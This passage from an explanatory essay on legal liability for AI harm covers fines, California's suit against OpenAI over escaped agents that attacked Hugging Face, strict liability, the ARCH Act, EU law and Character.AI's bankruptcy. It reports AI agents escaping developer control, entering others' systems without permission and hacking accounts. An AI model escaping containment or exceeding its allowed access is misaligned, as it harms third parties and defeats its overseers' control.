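Fining the developer for a share of the harm can give it too little reason to run a worthwhile test, although this rule looks fairest because the fines add up to the loss. Suppose that, given how customers use the agent, the test would have reduced the chance of this outage by two percentage points. The test costs $20 million and prevents an expected loss of $40 million, so the developer should run it. But under the share rule, the test would reduce the developer's expected fines by only 2 per cent of $600 million, or $12 million, so the developer would skip it.

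Under the full-harm rule, the test saves the developer an expected $40 million, so the developer runs it. The state would collect three times the loss if all three companies were careless, but a company could avoid the fine by taking proper care. Companies may still duplicate some effort under this rule. The operator could have prevented this outage for $2 million, although the developer's test would have protected other customers too. A law that fined only developers would give operators less reason to keep human approval switched on.

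The profit-based fine is the weakest deterrent. Running the test saves the developer only $1.2 million in expected fines, because the developer pays only if the outage happens. To deter the developer from skipping the test, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion, or 50 times the profit. A fine based on profit makes more sense when an inspector can discover that the test is missing before an accident.

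For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, $2 billion is a tenth of a year's sales. A small deployer might go bankrupt under either of the first two rules. The authority would also have to decide whether to deduct compensation a company had already paid, since otherwise the company would pay twice for the same loss. Under SB 53 as it stands, a developer that had promised the test in its framework would owe at most $1 million for skipping it, or 0.05 per cent of the loss.

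### California's suit against OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents lasted about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September his office announced that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said it would provide information about the incident and its response. But Bonta's office says the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

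California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The cited incidents include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

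The second claim is for public nuisance, which in California means conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

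The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. The state did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, but a breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices. The state may have relied on older laws because SB 53's duty to report a loss of control applies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

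Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. Those published warnings will make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the danger surprised it.

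California is seeking a court order that would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments at OpenAI, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also seeks disgorgement and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports a request for monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not list damages among its remedies.

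According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. Counting misleading statements to the public instead could produce a much larger total, as it did in the Johnson & Johnson case. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes another suit with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, although Florida also seeks damages.

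OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also said that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. These steps may persuade a court to order fewer changes, but they came after the attack. Similar failures at other laboratories don't settle whether OpenAI took enough care, though they may help it argue that the problem was hard for the whole industry.

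No court has yet ruled on the claims, and the outcome of the nuisance claim is hard to predict. California courts have let local governments use nuisance law against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance law to the sale of opioids and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. California's case against OpenAI concerns dangerous testing rather than the sale of a lawful product, so it may be closer to a traditional nuisance case, such as one against a neighbour who stores explosives carelessly.

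### When the loss is small and the danger is large

The direct loss from the July attack may have been modest. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data, product functions or service availability. But according to NPR, the lawsuit warns of attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. A fine equal to the loss at Hugging Face would not reflect that danger.

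Suppose an escape usually costs its victim $5 million, but one escape in 100 disables a payment network or several hospitals and costs $10 billion. The average loss is about $105 million. A fine equal to the actual loss is only $5 million in 99 cases out of 100.

The fine of $10 billion in the remaining case would make up the difference, but the developer may be unable to pay it. If it could pay only $2 billion, its expected fine for an escape would be about $25 million, less than a quarter of the average loss. With a $1 billion trigger, the developer would pay no fine for the ordinary escapes, and its expected fine would fall to $20 million. Managers who have seen many harmless escapes may also stop believing that a harmful one could happen.

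The authority could try to base the fine on the danger instead of the loss. In the example, it would add about $80 million to the fine for each escape, much as some proposals would award damages for catastrophes that did not happen. But the authority would have to know the chance of disaster. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the average loss would be about $15 million and the larger fine would be far too high. Tests that recreate the escape might narrow the range of estimates, but they would not show how often an agent would choose a hospital over a software company.

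Some remedies do not require this estimate. The authority can treat inadequate containment or monitoring as a breach and fine the developer for it, and a court can order better safeguards before anyone suffers a large loss. Disgorgement also does not depend on the victim's loss. If a developer saved $30 million by monitoring its agents too little, it would have to give up $30 million whether the agents cost other people $1 million or $1 billion. But disgorgement is a weak deterrent if most such savings go undiscovered.

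Penalising every near miss could also discourage developers from looking for them. An ninh Thủ đô reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. American aviation deals with a similar problem by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a programme run by NASA. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

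An AI regulator could offer developers the same bargain for escapes that cause little harm, but developers can report only the escapes they notice. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

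## Choosing a liability rule for AI harm

Fines go to the state, so if an escaped AI agent destroys a company's records, the company must sue to recover its loss. Its chance of winning depends on the liability rule. A legislature can leave such cases to existing law, under which developers are mostly liable only if they were careless, or it can make developers pay even when they were careful.

### What a victim must prove

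Under every rule, the victim has to prove her loss and that the developer's system caused it. The table shows what else each rule requires of her.

| Rule | What the victim must also prove | What the developer can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed her a duty of care and did not take reasonable precautions | It was as careful as a reasonable developer would have been |
| Product liability | The system is a product, and it was defective or lacked an adequate warning | The system is a service, or its design was safe enough |
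| Strict liability | The activity falls under the rule | Something else caused the loss |

Suppose an agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. To prove negligence, the hospital would have to find out how the developer tested and monitored the agent, and persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have done more. A product liability claim concerns the agent itself. In many American states the hospital would have to show that a safer design was available at reasonable cost, which takes much the same evidence as negligence. Courts in other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under strict liability the hospital would only have to show that the agent deleted the records.

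### The standard test of negligence

American courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected loss it prevents. Lawyers call this the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a 1947 case.

Suppose a $20 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $2 billion loss from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected loss falls from $40 million to $10 million. Because this $30 million reduction is more than the safeguard costs, omitting it is negligent. If the developer omits it and the loss occurs, the developer owes the full $2 billion, even though the loss might have happened anyway. A civil court requires the victim to show only that the omission more likely than not caused the loss, and the safeguard would have prevented three in four such losses.

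This calculation is easy only because the example supplies the probabilities. At these prices, the safeguard is worth buying if it cuts the risk by more than one percentage point. If the jury believed that the safeguard would have cut the risk to only 1.2 per cent, it would value the reduction at $16 million and find that the developer had taken reasonable care. Nobody has enough data on escaped agents to tell whether the safeguard would cut the risk to 0.5 or 1.2 per cent.

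Under strict liability, the court does not have to make this judgement. The developer pays for the loss in either case, so it has to make the estimate itself, and it usually knows more than a jury. It also has a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to ask about. Suppose a new monitoring method would cost $3 million and cut the remaining risk from 0.5 to 0.2 per cent, reducing the expected loss by $6 million. A developer that already has the recognised safeguard gains nothing from the new method under negligence, because it would not have to pay for an accident anyway. Under strict liability, the $6 million reduction would come off its own expected damages.

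Like a tax on harm, strict liability also affects how much risky activity a developer undertakes. Even with the $20 million safeguard, an expected loss of $10 million remains. If releasing the model would earn the developer $8 million, a careful developer would release it under a negligence rule, because the victims bear the remaining loss. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $2 million, so it would not release the model.

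Whether that is the better result depends on who else gains from the release. If people who pay the developer nothing would gain $5 million, society would be $3 million better off with the model, but strict liability would have prevented its release. Much of the dispute over the rule is about how large these outside benefits are.

### How far American law already reaches

In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues described three cases in which a developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells an agent to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal builds a worm with a model that the developer released without reasonable safeguards. The first case closely resembles the escape that led to the Hugging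 Face attack in 2026.

Courts have decided very little about liability for AI harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counts a dozen suits over ChatGPT's alleged role in deaths, mental distress and public nuisance. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that a nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition law over the Hugging Face attack.

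One uncertainty is whether a court would find the harm foreseeable, because a developer is usually not liable for harm it could not reasonably have foreseen. Developers' own warnings about cyberattacks make it harder for them to argue that such attacks were unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the concept is flexible, and that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

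The same difficulty affects misuse by third parties. A criminal's deliberate act can end the developer's responsibility if the developer could not have foreseen it. Even when misuse is foreseeable, courts sometimes decide that the seller owed no duty. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. States have also disagreed about when gun makers are liable for shootings, and they may disagree about AI too. A pending federal case may give some guidance. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) reports that a woman has sued xAI, but not the users who requested the images, because its chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images.

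Carelessness is hard to prove while the industry has few settled safety practices. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see the technology as socially useful. Another law professor, Anat Lior, said courts could sometimes infer fault from what happened, as they might if a driverless car ran a red light. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes making this a general rule. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a teenager to kill himself, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

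Ramakrishnan also notes that negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. If a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer usually owes no duty of care because the customer has lost only money. He proposes that courts recognise such a duty where the agent's behaviour would have been a crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it. This would help the defrauded customer, but probably not the shops in the earlier payments outage, because deleting files by mistake is neither a crime nor an intentional wrong.

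### Software as a product

Product liability could help victims who cannot prove carelessness, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product. A federal court in Florida allowed a product claim against Character Technologies by a mother who blamed its chatbot for her son's suicide. The company called its chatbot a service, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. The court replied that her claims concerned alleged design defects, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the question. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved it.

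Congress could settle part of the question by passing the AI LEAD Act. According to Stone, the Senate bill would apply product liability standards to AI developers and make companies that misuse a system liable for the harm. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue in federal court.

Product liability may still not cover the incidents that most worry legislators. Ramakrishnan points out that it generally covers products a company has sold or distributed. It would not cover an unreleased model that is stolen or that escapes from its developer's laboratory, as in the Hugging Face attack, and it may not cover open weights that the developer gives away.

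### Contracts that move the risk

A developer's contract with a business customer can limit what the customer may claim from the developer. It can also require the customer to indemnify the developer, which means repaying any damages the developer owes to others. An injured stranger is not bound by this contract and can still sue the developer. But if she wins $50 million, the developer may be able to recover the money from the customer, which then pays for a fault it could not see.

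Having customers indemnify the developer makes sense when the customer controls the risk. A hospital that switches off an agent's safeguards should not be able to make the developer pay for the resulting harm. Indemnities work badly for defects in the model itself, because a small customer can do little to test a frontier model and cannot retrain it.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making liability the main instrument of AI policy and using regulation to fill its gaps, the reverse of what Van der Merwe and colleagues had proposed. He starts from the externality problem that developers decide how much risk to take but other people bear much of it. A tax works well on carbon emissions because each tonne does roughly the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular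 emitter. With AI, he argues, an authority cannot price the risk in advance, but victims can often trace a particular harm to a particular system.

Weil prefers strict liability mainly because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. A negligence rule requires only established precautions, while strict liability rewards a developer for inventing better ones. He also expects strict liability to be easier for courts to apply, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. He wants legislatures to adopt the rule, since developers need to know about it before they act and case law may develop too slowly.

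A blog post by LawAI, a legal research institute, illustrates why negligence might not cover the decision to build a risky model. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether he should have bought a lighter car that would have done less damage. LawAI expects courts to treat AI the same way and ask whether a developer used standard safety techniques, not whether it should have built that kind of system at all.

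Ramakrishnan disagrees. Courts have found that a drug maker can be negligent simply by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take, and he sees no reason to treat the release of a dangerous model differently. Unlike the driver's choice of car, releasing an AI system that may attack strangers has no social custom to excuse it. He thinks a developer that said it could not have made its model safer would invite punitive damages. He found no case in which a developer had used that defence against a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour. Developers have instead claimed that they took reasonable precautions.

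His examples are convincing for products that courts consider too dangerous to sell, but less convincing for the many models with both large benefits and large dangers. This is because a jury would have to decide whether a company should have developed its main product, when it may well prefer to decide whether the company failed to run a test.

Courts could adopt strict liability without a new statute by treating frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that some risk to computer systems remains however carefully a developer works, as it does with dynamite. But courts rarely add to the category, and they usually apply it to people who carry out a dangerous activity rather than those who sell dangerous things. One influential restatement of American tort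 law also excludes any activity in common use, so the argument will get harder to make as more companies build capable models.

Legislators can ignore these limits, and have done so before. DT Next's *Product liability* cites legal scholar Bryan Choi's example of early aviation, on which lawmakers imposed strict liability. Many states later dropped strict liability for damage on the ground, after flying became safer and more common.

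### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a bill that any American state could adopt. The table sets out its main clauses.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who is liable | A developer that has carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP (a figure each state can change) and controls a general model capable of catastrophic harm |
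| Related companies | Included if they share day-to-day control of AI development; passive investors are not |
| Which harms | At least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Standard | Strict liability, with frontier development classed as abnormally dangerous |
| Several developers | Each owes the whole sum and can recover shares from the others |
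| Barred defences | The model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or against its design, or appeared to have intentions of its own |
| Open weights | Liability for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release, including harm from modified versions |
| Who is exempt | Independent deployers, integrators, resellers, cloud companies, users, toolmakers and universities, though other laws still apply to them |
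| Contracts | Liability waivers, forced arbitration and indemnities from customers have no effect |
| Who can sue | Victims, within six years of discovering the injury, and the attorney general |

The attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm disrupted critical infrastructure.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies the bill mainly on the grounds that victims lack evidence. The developer holds the records of its design, training and safety decisions, so outsiders can hardly prove negligence or a defect. Victims of smaller incidents face the same problem, but the bill does not help them. Families would still have to prove negligence under existing law if an incident killed 99 people, but not if it killed 100. Adding up deaths, injuries and property damage over twelve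 months makes the threshold easier to reach but does not remove it.

The infrastructure clause has no minimum sum, so it could cover the two-day payments outage if a court regarded the payments network as critical infrastructure. But the bill does not expressly change the rule against claims for purely financial loss, so each shop might still have to argue that it can recover its lost profits.

According to the institute's summary, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The bill's text, however, applies that threshold to the developer's largest training run, not to the model that caused the harm. A developer that has ever exceeded the threshold would therefore also be liable for a smaller model, if that model could cause a catastrophe. This closes a gap in ordinary compute thresholds, which can miss efficient models from leading laboratories.

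The bill might not cover a rich company that modifies another developer's model. The fine-tuner in the earlier example has never carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP, so it is not a frontier developer. If it removed the safeguards from the open-weight publisher's model and the model then caused a catastrophe, victims could use the bill only against the much smaller publisher and would have to sue the fine-tuner for negligence.

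It is also unclear whether a developer is liable when a terrorist uses the model to cause harm. The defences the bill bars concern the model's own behaviour, and the bill doesn't mention misuse. A developer could therefore still argue that the terrorist, not the model, was the legal cause of the harm.

### Objections and replies

By October 2026, strict liability had gained enough support that Kahn (2026) examined its drawbacks in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. He warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

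**Open weights.** The ARCH Act would make a developer that publishes a model's weights liable for five years for any catastrophe others foreseeably cause with them, and some developers would stop publishing. Ramakrishnan warns that outside researchers could then no longer study the models freely, the largest companies would face less competition, and defenders would lose tools for finding flaws in their own software.

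One reply is that publishers need a strong incentive for care because a release is irreversible. The bill also leaves them free to release models that could not cause a catastrophe. A harder problem is that the rule deters publishers unequally. Meta has much to lose, while a start-up with few assets, or a foreign publisher with none in the United States, can largely ignore a judgment. The rule could therefore stop the more cautious publishers from releasing models while the others continue.

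Even strict liability would not cover every effect of open release. Weil gives the example of Chinese laboratories that learn from a model Meta has published. If their progress led OpenAI to rush out a dangerous system, no court would hold Meta liable for the result. He suggests open release may need some direct regulation.

A developer that pays for every catastrophe involving its model has a reason to control how customers use it. Suppose a logistics company pays $10 million a year for access to a model, but the way it runs its agents exposes the developer to $15 million in expected damages. The developer could raise its price or demand better safeguards. It could also refuse to sell access and offer its own logistics service, which would leave customers with fewer suppliers. The ARCH Act strengthens this incentive by banning indemnities, so the developer could not make the logistics company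 repay it for damages under the Act.

That is a drawback, but the alternatives have drawbacks too. If indemnities were valid, developers could use their bargaining power to pass every risk to customers, as the Future of Life Institute says they already do. A narrower ban might allow an indemnity when the customer had broken a clear safety instruction. Such an indemnity would have given the operator in the payments outage a reason to keep human approval switched on.

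Meta made a related objection to SB 1047, arguing that many companies shape how an AI system behaves. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* replies that nearly everyone uses a model through its developer's own website or app, so the responsible company is usually obvious. This reply is weaker for agents that run on several companies' software than it was for chatbots.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes a developer pay for all the harm from its model when the developer receives only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a digital wallet. If the developer had to pay for the theft, it would have a reason to make the model a worse teacher. The rule could also lead a developer to make its model refuse reasonable questions about safe doses of a medicine.

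Weil replies that governments can reward the benefits separately, through grants, prizes or tax credits. Ramakrishnan doubts this would solve the problem, because a general subsidy does not change what the developer expects to lose from one particular answer. A subsidy for each useful answer would change that, but no agency could administer it.

The two positions are closer for the harms that matter most here. The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* describes Weil as more concerned with harm to people who never agreed to the risk than with how AI doctors or driverless cars serve their customers. The ARCH Act is narrower still and would not cover the stolen wallet or a single wrong dose. For catastrophes, the best counter-example to strict liability is a model that helps criminals attack computers but helps defenders even more, because the developer would be liable for the attacks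 and get no credit for the help to defenders.

A developer cannot lose more than it owns, and Ramakrishnan argues that this can make a negligence rule the better incentive for very large risks. In his example, a developer with $5 billion chooses among three safety programmes, and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The table adds each programme's cost to the damages the developer can expect to pay.

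| Programme | Chance of catastrophe | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence, if the advanced programme counts as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

The developer chooses the basic programme under strict liability but the advanced one under negligence, because proof of reasonable care there protects everything it owns.

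But a court applying the standard test correctly would require the comprehensive programme rather than the advanced one, because it costs another $150 million and prevents another $800 million of expected loss. The developer would then choose the basic programme under negligence as well, since $60 million is less than $200 million. Ramakrishnan's argument works only if juries give a developer some credit for each improvement, as he accepts. If the developer could pay the full $200 billion, it would choose the comprehensive programme under either rule. The better remedy may therefore be to ensure that developers can pay for the harm they cause.

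Liability of any kind, like fines for near misses, can discourage a developer from looking for risks. A test that reveals a serious risk gives future plaintiffs evidence that the developer knew about it. Strict liability reduces this problem because the victim does not have to prove fault, but knowledge of the risk can still lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone cannot govern frontier AI and that outside experts or officials need the power to check developers' investigations.

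**Judges and juries.** In a comment on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball predicts that lawyers would gradually stretch a rule for catastrophes to cover ordinary harm. He also doubts that "random judges and juries" should decide such technical matters. The ARCH Act's numerical limits would be hard to stretch, except for the vaguer one on infrastructure. His doubt about juries is at least as strong an objection to negligence, which requires them to judge a developer's precautions, whereas under strict liability they mainly have to decide what caused the loss.

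### European law

The European Union has chosen a form of product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive settles the argument about software by defining it as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it through the cloud. It treats the developer of an AI system as the system's manufacturer.

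A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's cybersecurity and its ability to learn after release. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates, or by its failure to supply necessary security updates. It can't exclude its liability by contract, or reduce what it owes by blaming a hacker who exploited a defect.

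The directive limits recoverable losses much more strictly. Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also recover for damaged property, unless they used it only for professional purposes, and for destroyed or corrupted data, unless they used it for any professional purpose. If an agent erased a family's photographs, the family would have a claim, but a company that lost its customer database the same way would not, and neither would the shops in the payments outage. Businesses must rely on a contract or on national law, which in most countries requires them to prove fault.

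The rules on evidence help with the problem the Future of Life Institute describes. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

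Two exceptions matter for frontier developers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product's defects. A manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Some developers may rely on that defence when a model behaves in a way that no known test would have revealed. Member states can remove the defence in some circumstances, so the outcome may differ between countries.

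The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help businesses and individuals bring claims based on fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty caused the AI system's harmful output, and they could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. AI Standard of Care's *EU AI Act liability* reports that the Commission dropped the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and confirmed the withdrawal that October. A European company attacked by an escaped agent therefore has to prove its case under national rules, without this presumption.

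### Shields from liability

Some legislators want to protect developers from lawsuits. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in Congress in 2025, would shield developers from certain claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes with AI tools, provided that the developers publish technical information about those tools. California's SB 813, as introduced the same year, offered developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. Supporters of such shields usually argue that a professional can check the tool's advice, or that an expert body can judge its safety better than a jury, but neither the professional nor the certificate compensates a stranger who gets hurt.

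California has also legislated in the opposite direction with AB 316, which prevents a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The ARCH Act contains a similar clause.

Section 230, a federal law passed in 1996, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites a Moody's analysis that found this protection may be less useful to AI companies because they contribute materially to the content. The law would be even harder to apply to an agent that breaks into a computer, because the injury does not come from a user's post.

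After the incidents of 2026, political support moved towards holding developers liable. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, prefer existing liability law to new rules. The Indian Express also names Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as supporters of liability for AI companies. Their agreement on liability leaves open what a victim must prove. Relying on existing law mostly means relying on negligence, and it is uncertain how negligence applies to misuse and financial loss.

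Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on 30 September 2026 senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

Criminal liability would be hard to apply to those attacks. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus event warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. Prosecutors generally have to prove a state of mind, although recklessness is enough for some offences. A manager who knew that agents had escaped and ran them again without better containment might be reckless. A manager who learned of the first escape from its victim probably would not be reckless, even if a civil court found the company negligent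 for failing to notice it.

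## Making sure developers can pay for very large harm

Even strict liability deters a developer only up to the value of what it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examined how this limit affects safety. A company is judgment-proof if it could owe more in damages than it can pay.

Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and one of its models could cause a $500 billion loss. A precaution that cuts the chance of that loss by 0.1 percentage points is worth $500 million to society (0.1 per cent of $500 billion). But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution is worth only $50 million to it. If the precaution costs $200 million, the developer will not take it, even under strict liability and even if every victim is certain to win in court.

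The developer also has no reason to limit a disaster that will bankrupt it anyway, as Weil points out in the magazine Noema. Suppose the chance of the disaster is 0.1 per cent and a second measure would reduce the loss from $500 billion to $100 billion. The measure would reduce the expected loss by $400 million, but the developer would save none of that money.

A large group can make the problem worse by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. If the subsidiary has $1 billion in assets and the courts cannot make the parent pay, the first precaution is worth only $1 million to the group.

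Shavell found that the problem is smaller under negligence because, as in Ramakrishnan's example, a developer that proves it took reasonable care protects everything it owns. But if the chance of disaster without the precaution were 0.2 per cent, that protection would be worth only $100 million to the developer, half what the precaution costs.

The same limit weakens fines. Suppose a breach would earn the developer $10 billion and the authority catches one such breach in ten. To deter the breach, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its expected cost is $5 billion, half of what it would gain. A fine that follows a catastrophe may add nothing to the developer's losses, because the victims' claims already exceed its assets. In an American liquidation, fines and punitive damages generally rank behind compensation, so the state would probably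 collect little.

A fine for omitting the precaution could be much smaller, just over $150 million if the authority always noticed the omission.

### What victims can recover from an insolvent company

Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It is far smaller than the developer in the example, but its case shows what happens to people with claims against an AI company that runs out of money.

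The Florida mother's claim was one of several lawsuits in which families blamed Character.AI's chatbots for suicides and other harm among teenagers. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, had agreed in principle to settle several of them. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that five settlements were neither final nor paid when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months later.

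A bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against the company. Lenders with collateral are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy. Unsecured creditors, who usually include injured people, share what remains. States can continue cases to enforce their laws, but they cannot collect money penalties outside the bankruptcy. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that 40 state attorneys general appeared in the case and that Character.AI wants to use it to resolve the states' claims as well.

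The amounts in Character.ai's bankruptcy are small. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* puts the company's estimated assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names two buyers. Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a permanent licence to some of the technology. A new company, Smirks and Pangs, would take over the app, the brand and the models. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* gives the price of that second sale as $24.7 million in cash.

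Suppose the company has no secured debt, the bankruptcy costs $15 million and the remaining claims total $90 million. After the bankruptcy costs, the $44.7 million in cash would pay about 33 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $3 million settlement would receive about $1 million.

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. Much of an AI company's value is expected future profit, which can disappear just when victims need the money. The owners of the $50 billion developer could therefore lose $50 billion in a disaster while the victims recovered much less.

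Character.AI has asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The buyers could then use the technology without owing anything to earlier victims, who would have to rely on the money from the sale. Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* reports that Disney required its deal to go through bankruptcy, citing the company's shrinking cash and growing legal risks, and offered jobs to most of the staff. A solvent company can thus acquire the technology and the people who understand it without taking on the claims.

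If the price is fair, this may still be the best result available to the families, since buyers pay more for assets that come without lawsuits, and a shutdown might have raised less. *Disney CTO Subpoenaed As Character.AI Sale Hearing Looms* (Zigterman, 2026) reports that the committee representing unsecured creditors has subpoenaed Character.AI's former chief executive, who now works for Disney. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that the court had scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December, but attorneys general who oppose the sales asked for a week's delay.

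Besides facing lawsuits, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing and staff. The filing does not automatically end claims against Google, so families who can hold Google responsible have a much better chance of being paid in full.

### Punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen

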